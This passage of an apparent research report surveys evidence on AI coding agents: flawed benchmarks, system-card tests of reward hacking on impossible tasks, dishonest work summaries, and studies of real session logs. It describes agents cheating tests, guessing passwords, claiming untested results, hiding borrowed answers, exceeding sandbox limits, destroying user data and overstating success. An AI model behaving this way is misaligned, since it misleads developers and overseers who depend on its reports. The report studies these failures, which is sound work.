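The researchers read 100 of the rejected changes and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. One of the logic errors involved the administration pages of Django, a framework for building websites. These pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a record, but to decide whether to show it, the existing code checked for permission to change records when it should have checked for permission to add them. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 made the button require both permissions, and the original tests never tried a user who could add records but not change them.

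### Tests that demand too much

Because the strengthened tests derive from the developers' fix, they can require behavior the issue didn't specify. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53, and corrected them before the final count. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Some cases remain doubtful, possibly including the example that opens Yu and colleagues' paper. An issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text at that point, so the developers' fix converts it. Twenty-five agent-written changes omitted the conversion and failed when a new test supplied a number as the password. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably judge the changes right or wrong.

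Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 90 of these verdicts, all on Django changes, for an experiment on AI reviewers. They reclassified eight of the 60 changes that had failed the strengthened tests as correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail such as the name of a helper function. They also found that three of the 30 changes that had passed were wrong. For 32 of the resulting 55 wrong changes, an AI model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour the failing test checks.

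If only the other 23 count as wrong, the one in five falls to about 7% by a rough calculation. This is a low estimate, since a behaviour that the issue leaves out can still matter to users. The sample is also small and comes from a single project. Shen and colleagues separately recounted the original verdicts for all 39 agents with published results and got 18.6%, close to the original one in five.

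The benchmark's tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One task came from a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The agent was given a description of only one, but the tests checked all three.

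These flaws matter for METR's study, which counted every change that failed the tests as one maintainers would refuse. METR had some evidence for this assumption, because its maintainers found a change that the tests had wrongly rejected in only one of the 27 issues they checked. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are more common among difficult tasks. The 24-point gap may therefore be somewhat too wide, but this would not affect the share of *passing* changes that maintainers refused.

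OpenAI also abandoned the benchmark because the issues and their fixes are public, and models have been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and was roughly right about which version of Django had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed.

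OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in several programming languages, where it found less memorisation. SWE-bench Pro's tests seem no better at catching wrong code. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and for 97 tasks at least one change that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. They had chosen only tasks that some agent had passed, so that share is larger than it would be across the full set.

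### Code that has to be extended

A change can pass every test and still make the next change harder. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly, across 36 problems with 196 total stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages require the tool to support other languages and then to search by code structure. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

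At each stage the agent starts a new session with its own earlier code and a new specification, but it never sees the tests. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example, and other tests cover errors and less obvious cases. The strictest score also requires every test from earlier stages to pass.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function *f* gets a mass,

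$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC, its cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with 100 lines and a CC of 20 has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4, each has a mass of 20, and erosion is 200 out of 400, or 0.5.

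None of the 15 models in the paper, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed a whole problem without failing a test. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by pasting in near-identical code for each new option. The table adds later models from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, as of late 2026. Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, helped fund the work.

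| Model | Core tests | All tests of the new stage | All tests, earlier stages included | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
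| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 473 human-written projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests in 69.4% of stages but passed all the tests of the new stage in only 31.6%. So in more than half of the stages where its program did what the specification plainly described, it failed at least one other test. A developer who tried the examples in the specification would have seen a working program. As with SWE-ABS, some hidden tests cover cases that the agent had to infer, and people may disagree about how obvious those cases were.

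The comparison with human projects is looser because the agents were told to solve the problem and were building new command-line tools and web services, while the human projects ranged from hobby code to major frameworks. Instructions also make a large difference. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such instructions mostly made the code cleaner at the start but did not stop it from declining from stage to stage.

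### Models released since mid-2026

The newest model that METR's maintainers reviewed dates from September 2025, and METR warns that later ones may do better. For those models, the closest substitutes for a maintainer's review are benchmarks that grade code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason for creating the first version of Cognition's benchmark. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped set its 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. Among other checks, the agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works.

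One task was to write a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, so no ordinary test of it would have caught the problem. But if somebody later redirected the function's messages, only the first line of a long warning would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the change.

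In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the same set, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The rise may not all be progress, because the grading changed between versions. For example, version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

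On Senior SWE-bench, which grades correctness and what its makers call taste, Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as tied for first at 34.7%. Neither this figure nor the FrontierCode scores can be used to update METR's "roughly half", because they mix changes that failed ordinary tests with changes that passed but fell short in some other way. METR's figure concerns only the second group.

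The strongest result in the agents' favour comes from a single large job. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents rewrote the live collaboration system of Proof, a document tool that kept crashing. Two senior engineers who did the same rewrite scored 89 and 96. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.5 for Claude Opus 4.7.

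## Tests that compare one model release with the next

The newest agents complete tasks that earlier ones could not, but they still often fail on hard tasks. Most benchmarks record only that an agent failed. An agent that stops and reports a missing file gets the same score of zero as one that invents the file's contents and claims success, even though only the invented contents are likely to end up in the finished software.

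To find out whether newer models fail more openly, researchers have to give successive releases the same test and compare what each does when it can't succeed. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their tests of a model at release. Anthropic's cards compare each new Claude model with several earlier ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable model in two versions: Mythos, for vetted partners, and Fable, for general use with more safeguards. Both versions use the same underlying model, so results for one mostly apply to the other.

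### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic gives models impossible coding problems to see whether they report that the problem is impossible or resort to reward hacking. For example, one test might require a function to return 5 for a certain input while another requires 6 for the same input, so no correct program can pass both. Any apparent success on such a problem is a cheat, so nobody has to judge whether an unusual solution is ingenious or a cheat, as they would on an ordinary task.

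Anthropic runs a similar test on tasks that a model carries out through a computer's screen. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gives the example of a request to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem, but it might write the missing email and send it.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on both kinds of task. The table shows how often each model cheated.

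| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding, no extra instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Screen, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Screen, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less in every row, and the instruction not to cheat had more effect on it than on the other model. The coding percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each came from 40 attempts. If so, the other model cheated in only three more attempts than Mythos Preview without the instruction, which could easily be chance, and in seven more with it, which is better evidence of a change. Even with the instruction, Mythos Preview still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks.

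Anthropic found that the next Mythos release, Mythos 5, cheated slightly more on the screen tasks than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, whatever instructions the models were given.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a training flaw that may have contributed. Some training tasks opened on a login screen the model had no password for, and the model could earn more reward by guessing one. Anthropic built a new test with similar login screens, using software that hadn't shown the flaw in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about 20% of runs.

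Anthropic then audited all its training tasks of this kind. About half either rewarded cheating or made it easy, and Anthropic removed those from future training until it could improve them. It had tested new tasks before using them, but the older models it tested them with couldn't find some of the cheats. A more capable model can therefore learn to cheat in ways that the tests missed.

These results come from models closer to commercial agents than the small models in Zhang's experiment. But they don't show how much the faulty rewards contributed, because every model guessed passwords and Anthropic had no other model to compare them with.

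### Summaries of sessions that went wrong

An agent that fails at a task without cheating still has to tell the user that it failed. To test whether a model does this, Anthropic shows it the record of an unsuccessful coding session as if the model had just carried it out. The session might have left tests failing, omitted a requested feature, or included a design decision that the user never approved. Anthropic ends by asking the model to summarise the work, so that it can't go back and finish the job instead.

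Anthropic varies that message. Some versions ask for a status report and others for a pull request description. Some are neutral, while others begin by praising the work. None asks whether anything went wrong. Anthropic counts a summary as dishonest if it leaves out the failures, even if every sentence in it is true. This standard is stricter than the one for an unfaithful report, since an omission is enough.

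Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the card, puts the rate at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The rate had already fallen with Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than every other Claude model in the comparison.

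Anthropic deliberately chose sessions from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user, so neither percentage estimates how often an agent misleads people in ordinary use. This selection may also have made the older models look worse, because if some of the sessions came from their own training, they were being retested on cases picked because they had failed. Still, a drop from about two summaries in three to one in twenty is hard to explain by selection alone.

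A more serious limit is that the evidence of failure is already in the record, so the model only has to mention it. Many of the errors described earlier left no such evidence because the agent's own tests passed. Better summaries help a developer when a test has failed, but they can't reveal a bug that the agent never noticed.

### False reports and borrowed answers

The September card doesn't include the summary test, so that series ends with Mythos 5. For a related measure in the same card, Anthropic used an automated classifier to search training records for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. Later models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, and Mythos 5.1 was at 0.18%.

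These rates are much lower than those in the summary test partly because they cover all kinds of episodes, including successful ones. The classifier also flags only clear contradictions, so it would probably miss some of the less obvious errors found in real sessions, such as the false assurance about database tables.

Cheating that earned a reward became rarer too. On a large group of coding tasks, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Attempts were far more common, with each model trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

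In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game during a chat in which it could not run code. It proposed two strategies and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had not run either. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the output described the passage as an invented experiment. This suggests that the false claim was not just a mistake, although Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions.

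Progress is harder to see when a model succeeds with help that it doesn't mention. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project, for instance in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5, released between the June and September cards, did so significantly more often. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than Mythos 5.1, but the samples were too small to establish a difference.

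Reusing code from the same project is often sensible. But whoever withdrew a fix may have had a reason, and a developer who doesn't know where the agent found the fix won't know to ask about it. These models had just solved the task, so pressure to hide a failure can't explain why they didn't disclose the source.

Asking models directly seems to make them more forthcoming. In a related test using Anthropic's internal systems, models came across answers they weren't supposed to see. Anthropic found that they acknowledged this in the vast majority of cases when asked in a follow-up message, but were less forthcoming in their first report. Even when instructed to disclose leaked information, Mythos 5 failed to do so about 25% of the time. All the models became less likely to mention such information when the instructions described using it as cheating.

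### The case that newer models fail more silently

Jamie Twiss argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026 that coding assistants were getting worse. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), which summarises the article, reports that Twiss believes the core models stopped improving during 2025 and may have got worse since. Twiss says that obvious crashes have given way to code that runs without errors but is subtly wrong.

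Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which supplies risk models to lenders and has a test environment for AI-written code. *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways* (brianpeiris, 2026), a forum thread about the article, quotes Twiss's estimate that a job that once took five hours with AI, and perhaps ten without it, now commonly takes seven or eight. This is one manager's impression, but Twiss also ran a small test.

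Twiss tested nine versions of ChatGPT on a short program that was supposed to add 1 to every value in one column of a table. The table had no such column, so editing the program couldn't fix the error. Twiss sent each version the error message ten times and asked for corrected code without commentary. Older models mostly pointed out the missing column or added a check for it. GPT-5 instead added 1 to each row's position in the table. Its code ran without an error but filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data.

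This is a clear example of a plausible-but-wrong change, but 90 answers to one question are weak evidence about coding in general. Twiss also asked for code alone, which ruled out the simplest honest answer, a sentence explaining that the column was missing. Newer models may follow such instructions more strictly than older ones. If so, the test partly measured how well models follow instructions, although a model could still have put a warning in a code comment.

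Twiss blames training and, according to *Are AI Coding Assistants Getting Worse?*, another summary, argues that inexperienced users have lowered the quality of the training data. If a company treats a user's acceptance of code as a sign that the code is good, and many users accept anything that runs, training will favour code that runs over code that is correct. This is possible, but Twiss's test can't distinguish it from other causes. Automated tests can reward the same behaviour without any users. Anthropic's login tasks, for example, rewarded models for guessing a missing password when they should have reported that they didn't have one.

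Results for later Claude models give Twiss's argument some support. The June card includes two sets of 500 requests that the model can't properly fulfil. In one set, the user asks for something the model has no tool to do, such as running a program or reading a file. In the other, the request refers to something missing, such as an attachment the user didn't include. Anthropic reports how often each model avoided inventing what it lacked.

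| Model | Tool unavailable | Material missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 invented missing material in 18% of cases, twice as often as Opus 4.8. Each set had 500 requests, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. The same tendency raised its share of correct answers on factual questions.

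Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to Twiss's. Anthropic gives the model a small program and a dataset with a planted flaw, and checks whether the model reports it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both found the flaw every time but handled it differently. In one case, two of 42 records had no age, and the program counted the missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user why. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, which reduced the average age from 37.0 to about 35.2. It called them a convention, explained that they lowered the results and offered to change them. A user who took the output without reading that note would have the wrong average.

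Mythos 5.1 seems to have partly reversed the earlier setback. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, it misrepresented files, tool results and user requests significantly less often than earlier models, and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. The audit differs from the June tests, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, the Claude results look more like a mix of gains and setbacks across releases than the steady decline Twiss describes. They don't refute Twiss's finding about ChatGPT, and they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra would report a failure.

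### Graders, artificial tests and models that notice them

Anthropic designs these tests, runs most of them, decides which to publish and uses Claude models as graders. For the September audit, a version of Mythos 5 played the users and simulated situations in about 4,100 sessions per model, and Mythos 5 judged the results. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had models grade bad behaviour with and without telling them that Claude was responsible. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards Claude, which is too little to explain large differences between releases.

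A grader may miss the same errors as the model it is grading, and those errors would be harder to detect. Outside testers have found problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. One caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the area the test was meant to confine it to, then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but acknowledges the gap in its testing.

The tests are also much shorter than real work. Anthropic calls its tests of diligence, including the session summaries, relatively simple "toy" evaluations. It expects these faults to occur mostly in long sessions, which the tests represent poorly. It still believes the summary test predicts which models will be more honest in real use, even if the percentages differ. The September audit also had limited coverage of very long sessions and of agents working together.

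Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could distort comparisons between releases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempts to detect such recognition from a model's internal activity. In 32% of audit sessions with Opus 5, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

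If models behave better when they suspect a test, some of the apparent progress may come from newer models spotting tests more often. Suspecting a test could also make behaviour worse. In some sessions Anthropic examined, Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action, perhaps because nothing real seemed to be at stake. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but says little about whether this makes its behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

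Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also says testers found that the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer reports are easier to check, but they can still be false.

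## Records of real working sessions

Logs of real sessions cover longer work than most of the AI companies' own tests, and they also record how developers reacted. The main public logs come from two tools, SpecStory and Entire. SpecStory saves a developer's conversations with an agent as text files in the project, while Entire records whole sessions and links them to the commits they led to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects Entire's public logs into a dataset that held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories by September 2026. These developers chose to publish their logs, so they are mostly early adopters working in public, and the results may not hold for private company code.

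### What developers objected to

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues combined SpecStory logs with an early release of SWE-chat to get 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or complained during the conversation. They used GPT-5.4 to list these episodes in each session with supporting quotations, and a second pass removed almost half of them for lack of evidence. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 that remained and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine.

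The episodes took seven main forms. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a task complete, but the feature failed on a missing database column |
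| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected 1961 where the function returned 1936 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed a presentation's shape when asked why one slide was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Used syntax that the developer's command line didn't accept |

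Faulty code ranks only fourth, but the ranking partly reflects which problems developers choose to mention. They may fix a small bug without commenting on it, but they are likely to complain when an agent repeatedly fails to follow an instruction.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing user data. The model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample, so the exact split is uncertain.

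These figures are less reassuring than they look because they cover only episodes that a developer noticed. Some errors did little harm only because somebody caught them early. The log showed a resolution in 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself.

### Fewer failures, but a larger share of false reports

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user messages trended down by about 0.8 a month. Over the same period, false self-reporting and violations of instructions grew as a share of all episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank.

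Both can be true because a share depends on the total. Suppose developers first raise 12 problems per 100 messages, and 2.4 of them (20%) concern false reports. Later they raise 6 problems per 100 messages, and 1.5 of them (25%) concern false reports. False reports have become rarer, but their share has grown because other failures have declined faster. Tang and colleagues report the trend only in the share, so the number of false reports per message could have risen or fallen.

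A change in how people use agents may also explain part of the pattern. Over time, the sessions shifted from agents built into a code editor towards agents that run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions. False reports made up 26.7% of terminal episodes and 20.4% of editor episodes. The shift to terminals would therefore lower the overall rate of episodes and raise the share of false reports even if no agent had changed.

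When Tang and colleagues analysed editors and terminals separately, the share of false reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The growth in broken instructions was significant in both, so it is the better-supported trend. The move to terminals is unlikely to explain all of the fall in the overall rate. By a rough calculation, the trend line falls by about 12 episodes per 100 messages over the whole period, more than the gap between editors and terminals.

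### Reports that did not match the record

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) measured false reporting without relying on developers' objections. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took at most one work report from each, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report's claims with the session's records, and another verified the result. The lack of a test was not enough for a claim to count as unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim and 57 contained three or more.

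To study what agents get wrong in their reports, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the agent, and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted the claims into four categories, and a few fell into more than one:

- **Overstated success (69.3%).** One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request never received it.
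- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** An agent stated as fact that one audio component had caused a program's silence, although its evidence didn't single out that component.
- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** An agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the previous version.

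The 69.3% is a share of these disputed claims, so it doesn't mean that 69% of reports overstate success. The collection also favours claims that users can easily see are wrong. Most users would notice a feature that fails on first use, but few would recount the items in a list.

Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands but not the gaps before the user's next message, when the user might be reading or testing, so the total time was probably longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the agent's claim.

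### How the database report went wrong

An agent can do real work and still report it falsely, as in the case of the missing database tables. The agent had promised the tables would exist because it had added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them when the server started.

An invented, simplified version of the routine shows the fault. Suppose the instructions for creating the tables look like this, where two hyphens mark a comment:

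```sql
-- One row per checkpoint
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER);
-- One row per transaction
CREATE TABLE transactions (id INTEGER);
```

The routine splits this text at the semicolons and tries to skip the comments:

```python
for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    text = chunk.strip()
    if text and not text.startswith("--"):
        database.execute(text)
```

The first chunk contains a comment and the instruction below it. The routine skips both because the chunk begins with two hyphens. The same happens to the second chunk. The loop finishes without an error but creates no tables.

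The agent had added the calls, and a reviewer could have seen them in the diff. But the records didn't support the further claim that the tables would exist. Listing the tables after a restart would have shown whether they did. An accurate report could have said that the server now called the routine at startup and that the agent hadn't yet checked for the tables. Yang and colleagues classify this mistake as treating an intermediate result as proof that something works, a pattern they found in 56 of the 339 disputed claims.

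If an earlier run had left the tables on the developer's machine, the restarted server would have worked, and the fault might have stayed hidden until somebody installed the program on a new machine.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims. It receives the report and the records of the work done before the report, but no records of what happened afterwards. It uses the four categories to pick out checkable claims and compare each with the records.

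In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

The headline score combines these two measures. Precision, P, is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector catches. The F1 score is

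$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score is 88.9% for unfaithful claims and 97.2% for faithful ones. Their average, called macro-F1, is 93.06%. The simple question scored 80.42%.

One report that only FaithDetector caught described a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards. That command normally creates the file.

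The test measured agreement with the researchers' own labels, and Yang and colleagues warn that those labels may share errors with the detector.

### How much of the code survived

Baumann and colleagues used the logs to measure how much agent-written code developers kept. They replayed each agent's edits in order, labelled every line it wrote, and checked which lines reached the final commit. In the April 2026 release of SWE-chat, 44.3% did, rising to 59.4% by September. Better agents may be part of the reason, but the dataset had also changed. It had grown from 205 to 707 repositories, and the share of sessions using Claude Code had fallen from 85% to 69%.

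Most of the lost code was lines that the user left out of the commit, which made up about 30% of everything the agents wrote. The researchers examined 100 of these deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form. Users had therefore discarded most of this code, but the audit doesn't show why. A user may delete working code after trying two designs, finishing an experiment or deciding against a feature.

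Survival does not prove that code is correct. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people wrote more of it. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group's commits and 0.15 in the second's. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less careful users.

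Records of what happens to code after a merge are no easier to interpret. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines written by agents and people in 215 repositories. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in the same repository. When they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed Devin's code being changed sooner, no more than chance would produce.

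### Why the rates differ so much

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of real reports, while Digital Applied gives 4.6% as Claude Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries in Anthropic's test. The figures are compatible because they describe different models doing different tasks. SWE-chat mixes many agents and model versions, and Yang and colleagues give no separate rate for Fable 5. In Anthropic's test, the failure is already in the record, whereas an agent in a real session may have to report on hours of its own work, including things it never checked.

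The rate of unfaithfulness also depends on whether reports or claims are counted. Yang and colleagues count a whole report as unfaithful if even one of its claims is, and the reports in their detector test had almost six classifiable claims each. By that count, 37% of the reports were unfaithful. Working backwards from the detector's scores gives a rate of roughly 20% per claim for the same reports.

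A stricter definition can lower the figure much further. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as deploying untested code. In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask the user questions, received sixteen empty answers, and recorded a specific decision by the user for each. An overconfident "all clean" after a partial check would usually not count as severe, but Yang and colleagues would include it in their figure.

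The reported rate of user objections varies in the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions. Tang and colleagues, who drew some of their terminal sessions from an earlier release of the same dataset, found about five failures per 100 messages. They count several complaints about one breakdown as a single episode and discard cases with weak evidence.

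Newer models can also overclaim often when the task changes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report what they had covered. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Fable 5 still missed at least one file in 53 of 100 runs, and in 39 of those it explicitly claimed a complete review. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.

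So the same model can have a rate of 4.6% in one test and 39% in another. One likely reason is that a failed test gives the agent an error message to mention, while a file it never opened leaves no such message. Across all twelve models, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### Errors that leave no trace

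The biggest gap in these logs is errors that nobody noticed. If a developer accepts a wrong change and moves on, the session contains no objection, so Tang and colleagues' method records no failure. The method also misses errors that the developer notices in a later session or fixes without telling the agent. Their counts therefore can't show how often agents make errors that look right, and the most convincing errors are the most likely to be missing.

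This also makes the falling rate of objections ambiguous, because agents may have improved or developers may have checked less. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users in those sessions pushed back about as often as other users, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. But a user who reads no code can still object to a broken button, while missing a security flaw.

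Yang and colleagues' check of the records avoids part of this problem because it can catch a false claim that the developer believed, but only if the records contain evidence against the claim or show that support is missing. If an agent misunderstood a requirement, wrote tests based on that misunderstanding and accurately reported that they passed, the record would contain nothing false.

SWE-chat omits some failures because Entire doesn't publish a session's log if the developer gives up and commits nothing. An AI model gave the sessions in the dataset an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The share of all sessions missing for this reason is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 10%, and those sessions deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. If it were 30%, the average would be 51.2.

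## Case reports: failures that cost trust, and a large project that held up

Some failures never reach a public log but become known when a user posts about them, reporters obtain internal documents, or a company publishes its own investigation. These accounts often cover what happened after the session, including who noticed the fault, whom they blamed and what the company changed.

### Replit's deleted database

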